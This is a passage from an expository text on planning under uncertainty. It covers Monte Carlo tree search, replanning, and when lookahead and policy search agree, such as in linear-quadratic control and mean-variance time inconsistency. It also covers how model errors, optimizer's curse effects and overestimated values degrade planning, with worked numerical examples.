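Tree search searches for good later decisions instead of assuming them, and mainly explores the parts of the tree that look promising. The best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps many times before each real decision.

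1. **Selection.** Starting at the present state, move down the tree. At each state $s$, choose the decision $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the average result so far, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, $N(s,x)$ counts the times the search has tried this decision there, and $c$ is a constant. Then draw a random outcome.

2. **Expansion.** On reaching a state that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
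3. **Simulation.** Estimate the value of the new state, either by following a simple rule to the end or from a stored value function.
4. **Backpropagation.** Go back up the path and update the averages.

The selection formula is upper confidence bounding again, with simulated trials in place of real ones. The bonus for a decision keeps growing while it goes untried, so the search never permanently rules out any decision.

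If the seller groups the second offers into ten equal bands, the tree has a separate decision for each band. The search gradually learns to accept in the bands above 1/2 and refuse in those below, so the estimated value of refusing the first offer approaches 5/8. The search assumes that the seller will make later decisions as the search currently does, and that beyond the edge of the tree the seller will follow the simple rule or earn what the value function predicts. With few simulations this assumption is poor, because the averages include many exploratory mistakes that the seller wouldn't make.

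Board games add a difficulty because the opponent makes half of the later decisions. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, models the opponent with AlphaZero's own policy. It also uses a neural network to suggest likely moves, which keeps the search tree narrow, and to evaluate positions, which keeps the tree shallow.

Powell's slides apply tree search to sending out a repair truck after a storm. The utility knows which customers have phoned to report a power cut but not which lines are broken, so the state includes a probability of damage for every line. A table of values for all such states would be far too large, but tree search only has to deal with the states it reaches. Having many possible decisions is a bigger problem, because the search has to try each one at least once. It can handle a choice among a few roads at each junction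 but not the assignment of a thousand trucks at once.

### When the forecast itself will change

All four methods usually treat the current forecast as the last one, even when a new one will soon replace it. Ghadimi and Powell (2022), in *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, consider wind forecasts that change every ten minutes, in a region where the combined output of the wind farms can fall from 5,000 to 1,000 megawatts in an hour or two.

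Let $f_{t,t'}$ be the forecast, made at time $t$, of the wind power at time $t'$. A standard model of how it changes is

$$f_{t+1,t'} = f_{t,t'} + \varepsilon_{t+1,t'},$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1,t'}$ is a random change that averages zero. The forecast for midnight made at six in the evening will go through six hourly changes before midnight. If these are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, the evening forecast has an error with a standard deviation of about 4.9 megawatts. By ten o'clock only two changes remain, and the figure is 2.8.

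A deterministic lookahead sets every $\varepsilon$ to zero. A stochastic lookahead with a fixed forecast includes the error, but all of it arrives at midnight. In both models the operator knows no more at ten than at six, so the operator never has a reason to wait for a better forecast.

Suppose that at six o'clock, a 10 megawatt-hour shortfall at midnight is as likely as no shortfall. Power costs \$40 per megawatt-hour now, \$50 at ten and \$100 at midnight, and any stored energy left over is worth nothing. Buying now costs \$400. If the forecast is treated as fixed, waiting appears to cost \$500 on average, whether the operator buys at ten or waits until midnight and buys only if there is a shortfall. So the operator buys now. But if the ten o'clock forecast will show whether the shortfall is coming, the operator can wait and buy at ten only if it is, at an average cost of \$250.

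Ghadimi and Powell say that they have never seen a lookahead model that includes changes in the forecast, and that researchers underestimate how much this matters. Including them makes the forecast part of the lookahead model's state, which brings back the 24 extra numbers that make value functions so difficult. A two-stage programme doesn't solve the problem, because in it everything becomes known immediately after the first decision. It would give the right answer in this example, but if the ten o'clock forecast were still unreliable, it would make waiting look too good. Ghadimi and Powell prefer to keep the simple lookahead and tune it.

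### Solving again every period

Solving the lookahead model again in each period corrects much of what the earlier plan got wrong. Each new plan starts from the battery's actual charge and uses the latest wind forecast. A seller who makes one deterministic plan at the first offer and sticks to it will accept any second offer if the first is below 1/2. This seller averages 0.625, and planning again at the second offer raises the average to 0.6875.

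The remaining gap to 0.695 comes from the first decision, which the seller made without allowing for a second plan. New plans can only correct decisions that are still open, and a seller who accepted 0.55 no longer has the item when the second offer arrives. Similarly, the battery operator who bought power at six gets a better forecast at ten but has already paid the \$400.

They also take computing time, and must finish before the decision is due. Ghadimi and Powell point out that an energy-storage operator might have to solve the model every five to ten minutes, which would be hard with a stochastic lookahead. In *WorldPlanner* (2025), a robot pushes a T-shaped block to the centre of a board, using a learned model to predict the results of its movements. A tree search takes up to five minutes on average to produce a plan, so the robot searches only once, at the start. A simpler lookahead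 then keeps the block on course, taking a couple of seconds at each step to plan 0.8 seconds of movement. That delay would be too long for balancing an aircraft.

A two-stage problem with 100 scenarios is about 100 times as large as the deterministic one, and Powell and Ghadimi say such models are much harder to solve in the field. Solution time matters even more when testing the policy. If each hourly decision takes 100 seconds instead of one, simulating a year takes ten days instead of a few hours and produces only one noisy sample of the policy's performance.

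## With a perfect model, would the two approaches choose the same actions?

The lookaheads in the last section fell short because they simplified the future to save computing time. Lookahead and policy search would make the same decisions, apart from ties and states that never come up, if the model were exact, the state included everything relevant, the objective were the average of a sum of rewards, computing time were unlimited, and the policy could take any form.

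The two approaches agree because one policy is best from every state. An exact lookahead makes that policy's decisions in whatever state it reaches. Policy search looks for the highest average total from the start, and no policy can have a higher average than one that is best from every state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) proves the converse, that a policy with the highest possible average is also best from every starting state, except perhaps some that have no chance of occurring. A baker who never holds more than 40 loaves can therefore tune a rule perfectly without learning what to do with 90, whereas a lookahead would work that out if the baker ever had 90.

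The seller can check this with a separate threshold for each offer, $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second. The average price is

$$\frac{1-a^2}{2} + a\cdot\frac{1+b-b^2}{2}.$$

The part containing $b$ is largest at $b = 1/2$, where the second fraction equals 5/8. The whole expression is then largest at $a = 5/8$. The seller found these same thresholds earlier by working backwards.

### Two routes to the same gain matrix

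Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that the two approaches also agree on a linear-quadratic problem that never ends and has a random starting state but no later noise. For example, the state could be a single number that follows $S_{t+1} = S_t + x_t$, with cost $S_t^2 + x_t^2$ in each period.

Working backwards with Bellman's equation gives the decision $-0.618S$, as before, at a cost that settles at about $1.618S^2$.

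Policy search starts from the rule $x = -kS$ and needs no value function. Under this rule the state shrinks by a factor of $1-k$ each period, so the total cost is a geometric series,

$$S_0^2\,(1+k^2)\big(1 + (1-k)^2 + (1-k)^4 + \dots\big) = S_0^2\ \frac{1+k^2}{2k-k^2},$$

for $k$ between 0 and 2. The fraction is 2 at $k=1$ and 1.667 at $k=0.5$. Its lowest value is 1.618, at $k = 0.618$, so the search finds the same rule and the same cost.

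With many state variables, $k$ becomes the gain matrix $K$ in the rule $x = -KS$. Let $S^\top P_K S$ be the cost of starting in $S$ and following $K$ forever. Fazel and colleagues show that the slope of the average cost $J(K)$ is

$$\nabla J(K) = 2\big[(R + B^\top P_K B)K - B^\top P_K A\big]\,\Sigma_K,$$

where $\Sigma_K$ adds up $S_t S_t^\top$ over the states in a run. The bracket is zero exactly when $K$ gives the best decision now for someone who will follow $K$ from the next period on. Bellman's equation imposes the same condition. So if the starting states vary in every direction, the slope is zero only at the matrix that Bellman's equation gives. In the one-number problem at $k=0.5$, the bracket is $2.667 \times 0.5 - 1.667 = -0.333$, which means that a larger $k$ would cost less.

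It wasn't obvious that a search would find the optimal $K$, because with three or more state variables, two matrices can each have a finite cost while the matrix halfway between them has an infinite one. Fazel and colleagues showed that the excess cost of any $K$ is at most a constant times the squared size of the slope, so a $K$ where the slope is nearly zero is nearly optimal. They also proved that the search works when it has only simulated runs and doesn't know $A$, $B$, $Q$ or $R$. However, the search needs a starting rule with finite cost. In the one-number problem, $k = 2.5$ makes the state grow by half each period, so the cost is infinite and there is no slope to follow. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the result to problems that are close to linear-quadratic.

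Bhandari and Russo give a simpler explanation of why the search succeeds. Improving a linear rule by one step of Bellman's equation gives another linear rule, so the search can always improve without leaving the set. The search can fail if the set contains the best rule but lacks this property. Their counterexample has two positions, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving costs 2. Each rule in the set chooses "right" with the same probability $\theta$ in both positions, and $\theta = 1$ is the best policy.

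Suppose each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we start on the left. Always choosing left costs 10 in total, and always choosing right costs 2. Choosing right with probability $\theta = 0.05$ costs 10.9, because a rare move to the right is almost always followed by a move back. A search that follows the slope from any $\theta$ below about 0.35 therefore ends at $\theta = 0$, where the policy always chooses left. A grid search would easily find $\theta = 1$, so the failure comes from searching in small steps rather than from the goal of policy search.

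### When the form is too simple

If the seller has to use one threshold for both offers, the best is 0.577, whereas exact lookahead uses 5/8 for the first offer and 1/2 for the second. The model is exact, so the difference comes from using a single threshold. The single-threshold rule accepts a first offer of 0.6 that lookahead refuses, and refuses a second offer of 0.55 that lookahead accepts. The two methods make different decisions in about 9% of sales, but their average prices differ by only 0.4%.

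Under the restriction, the best rule also depends on the starting point. A seller who has refused the first offer and tunes the single threshold again would choose 1/2. The unrestricted policy's two thresholds are right from any starting point.

### When different states look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) includes an example with two states and two decisions, A and B. In state 1, B earns \$1 and leads to state 2, while A loses \$1 and leaves the state unchanged. In state 2, A earns \$1 and leads to state 1, while B loses \$1 and leaves the state unchanged. Someone who can see the state can earn \$1 every period, which is worth \$10 in total if each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

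Now suppose the two states look identical and the policy has no memory, though the person still knows all the rules. Always choosing B earns \$1 at most once and then loses \$1 forever, for a total of −\$8 from state 1 and −\$10 from state 2. Always choosing A is just as bad. Tossing a coin each time averages zero, because in either state one decision earns \$1 and the other loses \$1. If both starting states are equally likely, no other mixture does better. The loss from using a deterministic rule instead of the coin grows in proportion to the stakes, so it can be arbitrarily large.

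In a fully visible problem, randomising can't help, because a coin toss between two decisions is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. This is why Bellman's equation can use only the value of the best decision. In the example, however, the probability of choosing B also affects which state the person will be in next time. Someone who always chooses B is nearly always in state 2, where B loses.

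A lookahead without memory also gets stuck, even with the exact model. If it assumes at every decision that the two states are equally likely, A and B look equally good, and a program that breaks ties in favour of B will always choose B.

There is also no longer one memoryless policy that is best from every state. An agent certain to start in state 1 does very slightly better by choosing B 53% of the time, while one certain to start in state 2 does very slightly better by choosing A 53% of the time. Singh and colleagues show that this happens in general, and recommend judging such policies by their average reward per period instead of the discounted total.

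The two approaches agree again if both can use memory. A person who chooses B first and receives \$1 can tell that the state was 1 and is now 2, so they know the state from the second period on. Powell generalizes this by counting beliefs about hidden quantities as part of the state. A lookahead that does so averages \$9, because only the first decision is a guess. Policy search over rules that can use the previous decision also reaches \$9, by alternating A and B. In more complicated problems, the belief can be hard to calculate, and people often use a memoryless rule instead. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, such rules often do fairly well, but finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

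### When the objective is not a sum

Suppose the seller dislikes uncertainty and wants to maximize the average price minus twice the variance of the price. Economists have used objectives of this kind since Markowitz's work on investment in 1952. Policy search can maximize this score directly by simulating many complete sales for each pair of thresholds and calculating the average and variance of the prices. The best thresholds are about 0.536 and 0.414, which give an average price of 0.689 and a variance of 0.047, for a score of 0.596.

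Suppose the seller refuses the first offer and the second is 0.38. The plan is to refuse this one too. But a seller who recalculates at this point accepts, because accepting gives 0.38 with no variance, while waiting gives an average of 0.5 with a variance of 1/12, for a score of 0.333. A lookahead that replans at each offer uses thresholds of about 0.498 and 0.333. Measured from the start, it scores 0.591, and its average price and variance are both lower than the plan's. *Bellman type strategy for the continuous time mean-variance model* (2020) reports the same pattern for a replanning investor.

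The plan is to refuse 0.38 because a sale that far below the average adds a lot of variance when calculated at the start. By the second offer, a high first offer is no longer possible, and the new calculation leaves it out. Averages don't cause this inconsistency, because today's average is the average of the averages one will calculate tomorrow. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) attributes the inconsistency to the fact that variance lacks this property.

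*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a small example in which the difference is much larger. A person can stop with nothing or take a gamble that pays \$0 or \$1 with equal probability. After the gamble, the person may take an extra \$1. The aim is the highest average total with zero variance. The best plan is to gamble and take the extra dollar only after losing, so that the total is always \$1. But after a win, a replanner takes the extra dollar, because the first dollar is already certain and the extra one adds no variance. Seen from the start, the total is now either \$1 or \$2, which violates the zero-variance condition. A replanner who foresees this has to refuse the gamble and gets nothing.

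The economist Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had found the same conflict in a different setting, where a person gives less weight to later benefits. Suppose benefits count fully now, at 0.6 in a year and at 0.5 in two years. Today the person prefers 13 units in two years to 10 in one year, since 6.5 is more than 6. A year later, the 13 units count as 7.8 and the 10 units count fully, so the person takes the 10. Strotz showed that the person will stick to the plan only if the discount rate is constant. Otherwise the person can bind themselves to the plan, which he called precommitment, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

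The loss from consistent planning depends on the horizon. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, compare precommitted and consistent strategies for an investor who divides money between a safe bond and risky assets. In their numerical example, the two strategies are equally good over one period. By their formulas, the precommitted strategy improves the objective about 20% more than the consistent one over ten periods, and about three times as much over fifty.

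They also show that Bellman's equation works again if the state is the whole probability distribution of wealth instead of the investor's actual wealth. A simpler method is to calculate a target before the first offer and keep it fixed. The seller's plan is the same as minimising the average squared distance between the price and 0.939. This is an ordinary average, so a lookahead that keeps 0.939 as its target follows the plan exactly. Tuned thresholds also have to stay fixed, because a seller who retunes them after the first offer will depart from the plan.

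### Keep to the plan or replan?

Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan just because it once looked best. According to Cong and Oosterlee (2016), Basak and Chabakauri similarly object that after the first step a real investor is on only one of many possible paths and may have reason to abandon the original plan. On this view, a strategy is good only if the investor will still want to follow it later. *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* derives such a strategy for the portfolio problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add that a precommitted plan can lead someone who has had good luck to seek losses in order to keep the variance down.

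The case for keeping to the original plan is that it does best on the objective the person chose, and that the other possible paths sometimes occur too. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturer who wants to deposit as much material as possible on many components while keeping them similar. Each component follows its own path, so the variance measures actual differences between finished components. A controller that replans partway through each component, ignoring the differences that have already arisen, may still make them similar, but it can't balance amount and similarity better than the original plan does, and will usually do worse. A dealer who sells thousands of items and wants high but steady prices is in the same position. Cong and Oosterlee consider precommitment suitable for pension plans.

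Someone selling a single item has much less reason to refuse 0.38 because of a high first offer that never came. The problem seems to be the objective. If low prices are what the seller dislikes, maximising the average of a function that penalises them, such as the square root of the price, expresses this better than a variance does. Both approaches then agree again, and with the square root the seller accepts a second offer above 4/9 whether the calculation takes place before or after the first offer.

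## How much does a lookahead lose when its model is wrong?

Lookahead and policy search agree when the model is exact, but the models people plan with always contain errors. The baker's demand forecast may be two loaves too high, or a robot's model may understate the floor's friction. An error of a few percent can barely affect performance in one system but send another out of control.

### How one-step errors add up

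Suppose a model's prediction for the next period is always off by $b$, and the system multiplies any error already present by $a$. The error in the predicted state then follows

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b.$$

The baker's unsold bread keeps, so $a = 1$. If the demand forecast is two loaves a day too high, the planned stock for a week from now is 14 loaves too low. In a heated house, old errors fade as heat leaks out. With $a = 0.8$ per hour and hourly predictions that are off by one degree, the total error never exceeds five degrees. When a robot balances a pole, errors grow, because the further the pole leans, the faster it falls. With $a = 1.2$, an error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 26 millimetres after ten steps and 187 after twenty.

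The simulation lemma does a similar calculation for total rewards. It comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Take a problem that goes on forever, with a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward between 0 and 1 in each period. Suppose the model's expected reward is never off by more than $\varepsilon_R$, and the model never puts more than a fraction $p$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then for any fixed policy, the value calculated in the model differs from the true value by at most

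$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, we can start with the error in a single period. The model misstates the reward by at most $\varepsilon_R$. It also sends a fraction $p$ of the probability to the wrong place, which changes the later total by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that can be earned from there. With that later total discounted by one period, the error is at most $\varepsilon_R + \gamma p/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can occur in every later period, and the discounted sum over all periods is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times this amount.

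Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of periods that matter, the value error caused by wrong rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while the value error caused by wrong transitions can grow with its square. Suppose the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability per period. With $\gamma = 0.95$, no policy can earn more than 20, and the lemma's bound on the error is 3.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum is 100 and the bound is 99. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the bound is 398, which exceeds the maximum of 200.

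Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the lemma overcounts because it lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. After $t$ periods, at least $(1-p)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place. Using this, they get the bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

which gives 3.2, 50 and 133 in the three cases. They also show that no smaller bound could hold in general. In their example, a person earns 1 per period forever, but the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per period of dropping into a state that pays nothing. After 100 periods, the model gives only a 37% chance of still earning anything.

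Someone who finds the best policy for a wrong model and then uses it in reality loses at most twice this error, because the model's value can be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss could be as much as 6.4 out of 20. But this is a worst case, like the earlier bound for greedy policies. Lobel and Parr's example has no decisions, so even a 50% error in the value causes no loss.

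### How far ahead to plan

Model errors accumulate as a lookahead plans further ahead, but a longer lookahead also depends less on rough end values. With an exact model, each extra period multiplies the effect of errors in the end values by $\gamma$. In the earlier example of a shop that could earn \$100 a day, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and value estimates within \$10, a one-period lookahead could lose up to \$380. The most it could lose falls to about \$240 with ten periods and \$86 with thirty.

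A wrong model adds at most $\gamma p \times \$2{,}000$ to the error for each period of planning, since the shop can earn at most \$2,000 in total. If $p$ is 0.0001, this is 19 cents, and the worst-case loss falls from \$388 with a one-period horizon to \$152 with a very long one. If $p$ is 0.001, the worst-case loss rises from \$456 to \$1,520 over the same horizons. In this calculation, a longer horizon helps if the model's errors, discounted and summed over all future periods, come to less than the \$10 error in the end values.

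In experiments, an intermediate horizon often works best. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a learned model on four simulated control tasks, with a planner that normally looks six steps ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Compared with looking six steps ahead, looking 20 steps ahead made planning take three to five times as long and lowered the score by 9% to 86% on three of the tasks.

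*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses the term "effective planning horizon" for the length beyond which looking further ahead doesn't increase a battery's profit, even with perfect information. The best horizon when forecasts are uncertain is a separate quantity.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains a less obvious reason to plan over a shorter horizon. It uses two discount factors. The first, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the problem and is used to evaluate policies. The planner chooses the second, $\gamma$, and a smaller $\gamma$ means a shorter planning horizon.

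For a given reward function, the number of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities never falls as $\gamma$ rises. With $\gamma = 0$, there is only one, barring ties, which takes the highest immediate reward. For a problem with ten states and two decisions, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Planning in a model estimated from a few observations therefore resembles tuning a rule on a few simulated runs, because in both cases having more candidates makes it more likely that a poor one looks best by luck.

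Their bound on the loss has two terms:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each decision in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and decisions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from the model's errors. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so the best $\gamma$ should rise with the amount of data.

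Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two decisions. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random decisions per dataset. They estimated a model from each dataset, found the best policy for that model at various planning discounts $\gamma$, and evaluated the policies with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. A discount of 0.65 corresponds to looking about three periods ahead, compared with about a hundred for 0.99.

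The same pattern appeared in tree search on a problem called RockSample. The model was accurate, but the search used only a limited number of simulated runs from it. An intermediate depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of runs went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

A lookahead picks the plan that looks best in its model, which favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 11, and the model rates it correctly. There are also unfamiliar plans that are all worth 10, which the model rates with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A single unfamiliar plan is rated above 11 about 16% of the time. With ten unfamiliar plans, the chance that at least one is rated above 11 is 82%. With a hundred, it is practically certain, and the highest rating averages about 12.5.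 The planner then chooses a plan worth 10 and expects about 12.5, even though the model is right on average about each plan.

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, credits Smith and Winkler with describing this effect as the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It also proves that the loss depends only on the model's errors on two plans, the chosen one and the best one. In the example, the model overrated the chosen plan by 2.5 and was right about the best, so the loss could have been at most 2.5, and it was 1.

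Random errors are a mild case. A learned model is usually least accurate for actions missing from its training data, and a search over all possible actions can reach many of them. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, trained a small neural network on 206 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The network learned to imitate the demonstrations and to predict the effects of actions. Imitation alone covered 72% of the target on average. A planner that used the network's predictions to compare 256 variations of the imitated plan covered 44%.

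Pandya then added simulated results of randomly altered actions to the training data, and the planner's coverage rose to 78%. Even then, the model predicted that the chosen plans would move the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they moved it only 1.2 pixels closer.

Searching longer with a wrong model can produce worse plans. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws random plans, keeps those that the model rates best, draws new plans near them, and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's confidence in the plans rose while their real results got worse.

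*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that a program that learns by trial and error gets feedback when an action turns out worse than expected, but a planner with a fixed model does not.

Stronger optimisation doesn't always do more harm, however. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample random plans. All of them overestimated the total reward they would receive, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. Much of this overestimate probably came from the value function, which the training method had deliberately made optimistic. There was no sign that adding gradients to the sampling planner made it exploit the model more.

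### Why the loss can be small

One reason is that replanning gives errors little time to accumulate. The baker's plan for next Sunday may be off by 14 loaves, but tomorrow's order depends mostly on tomorrow's forecast, which is off by only two. *HaM-World* likewise notes that its planner never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of replanning. On two simulated navigation tasks, planners using learned models failed in 179 of 600 attempts after carrying out their first plan, but in only 33 after observing the result and planning again twice. Replanning helped much less on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. With one model, the planner failed in 23 of 150 attempts after the first plan and still failed in 19 after the third.

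Another reason is that small mistakes in a decision often cost very little. The one-number linear-quadratic problem, where the best rule is $x = -0.618S$, shows this exactly. The true growth factor of the state is 1, but suppose the planner's model is $S_{t+1} = \hat a S_t + x_t$. The best rule for that model is

$$x = -kS, \qquad k = \frac{\hat a\, p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{where } p = 1 + \frac{\hat a^2 p}{1+p}.$$

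If $\hat a$ is 1.05, an error of 5%, the resulting rule's cost is 0.3% higher than that of the best rule. The cost is 1.3% higher with an error of 10%, and 5.2% higher with 20%. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost, because the error in $k$ is roughly proportional to the error in the model, and the cost is flat at its lowest point, so it rises with the square of the error in $k$.

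*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) bounds the extra cost of a wrong model for linear-quadratic problems in general. Certainty equivalence means treating the estimated matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ as if they were exactly right. If neither is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data reduces the extra cost about a hundredfold.

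The condition that $\varepsilon$ is small enough matters most for systems that are unstable without control. Suppose the true state doubles each period without control, $S_{t+1} = 2S_t + x_t$. If the model's growth factor is 10% too low, the resulting rule costs 9% more than the best one. If it is 25% too low, the cost is about three times the minimum. If it is 30% too low, the rule is too weak to stop the growth, so the state rises by about 1.4% each period and the total cost is infinite.

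Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method by Dean and colleagues, which designs the controller to allow for errors in the model. The earlier method's guarantee covers larger errors, but its bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. So it is better to allow for errors when the model is rough and to ignore them when the model is accurate. Dean and colleagues had already seen this pattern in experiments.

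### Beyond linear systems

*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems whose form is known but whose parameters are not. After each episode, the learner updates its parameter estimates and acts as if they were exact. If the squared error shrinks like $1/n$ after $n$ episodes, the total loss over $N$ episodes grows roughly like $\log N$, because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ grows that slowly. The sum is about 7.5 after a thousand episodes and 14.4 after a million.

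This requires the system to depend smoothly on its parameters and the best policy to produce data that reveal those parameters. The second requirement fails for the battery operator who always buys the same amount, and it generally fails in linear-quadratic problems when both $A$ and $B$ are unknown. Without it, Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the total loss grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

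Kohler (2026), in *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems*, analyses model predictive control that updates its parameter estimates as it runs and treats the latest ones as exact. The tracking error and any violations of the state limits grow in proportion to the noise, the disturbances and the changes in the true parameters. For systems that are stable without control, this guarantee holds however uncertain the parameters are. For others, such as a quadrotor, it requires small parameter uncertainty and a starting point within a certain region.

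When the dynamics are known but the present state is not, a certainty-equivalent policy estimates the state and takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound the loss from this policy when costs and transitions change smoothly with the state. If they change at a limited rate, the bound is proportional to the expected estimation error, a weaker guarantee than one proportional to the squared error.

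Bozkurt and colleagues also give a case that certainty equivalence handles badly, in which a decision-maker can pay for a test that reveals the true state. A policy that treats its estimate of the state as exact gives the test no value, so it never pays for one, even when the test is cheap and would prevent an expensive mistake.

### Optimal for the model, with no safety margin

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state. The best policy uses the model to estimate the state, then applies the usual linear rule to that estimate. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* shows that there is no general guarantee of how wrong the model can be before such a controller stops working. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through his counterexample.

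The system has two state variables that run away if left alone, and the controller measures only the first, with noise. Let $m$ be the true strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model, so a correct model has $m = 1$. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost, and $\sigma$ the intensity of the random disturbances. With $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, the system can be stable only if

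$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

For $q = \sigma = 1$, this means $m$ must be between 0.875 and 1.056. An actuator 6% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable. With $q = \sigma = 100$, an extra 0.7% is enough, and with $q = \sigma = 10{,}000$, about 0.01%. Large enough values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make the margin arbitrarily small.

If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the best rule would keep the system stable with any actuator at least half as strong as modelled. The trouble arises because the controller estimates the unmeasured variable partly from the expected effects of its past actions, and this estimate is wrong when the modelled actuator strength is wrong.

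Doyle's example is compatible with the squared-error result, which also covers noisy measurements, because Mania and colleagues guarantee a small loss only when the model's error is below some limit. Doyle's example shows that this limit can be tiny. A controller that is optimal for its model therefore has no guaranteed tolerance for error in that model, and Doyle concluded that designers have to test the tolerance of every design.

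### When the search or the end values are at fault

When planning with a learned model fails, people tend to blame the model's predictions. Several 2026 experiments tested that explanation by varying the model and the search separately.

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chang, Henaff and colleagues compared two similar learning programs on simulated robots. TD-MPC2 chooses actions by searching three steps ahead in a learned model and adding a learned value for the final state. MR.Q learns a similar model but acts directly from a learned policy. They added the same search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks but made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17, although the two models were about equally accurate. On one group of tasks, where 1 is the score of an older standard method, adding search lowered MR.Q's average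 from 1.46 to 0.67.

Chang and colleagues traced the harm to the learned values, which are supposed to measure how well the learned policy does. When search chooses the actions during training, the data contain the search's actions, but the value updates still use the values of the policy's actions. Values are unreliable for actions missing from the data, and the policy favours actions whose values are too high. Chang and colleagues measured this overestimation directly and found that adding search to MR.Q greatly increased it. Search helped on only one task, which had the least overestimation.

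Their remedy was to train ten value functions and always use the lowest of the ten estimates. With this and a few smaller changes, the program with search scored 1.54 on the same group of tasks. Going back to two value functions lowered the score by 0.63, and undoing any other change lowered it less. But on a second group of tasks, the version with search scored 0.81, against 0.84 for the original MR.Q, so search still wasn't worth its computing time there.

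This is good evidence that overestimated values were the main cause, since the fix left the prediction method almost unchanged. But the search looked only three steps ahead, so the model's own errors had few steps over which to accumulate.

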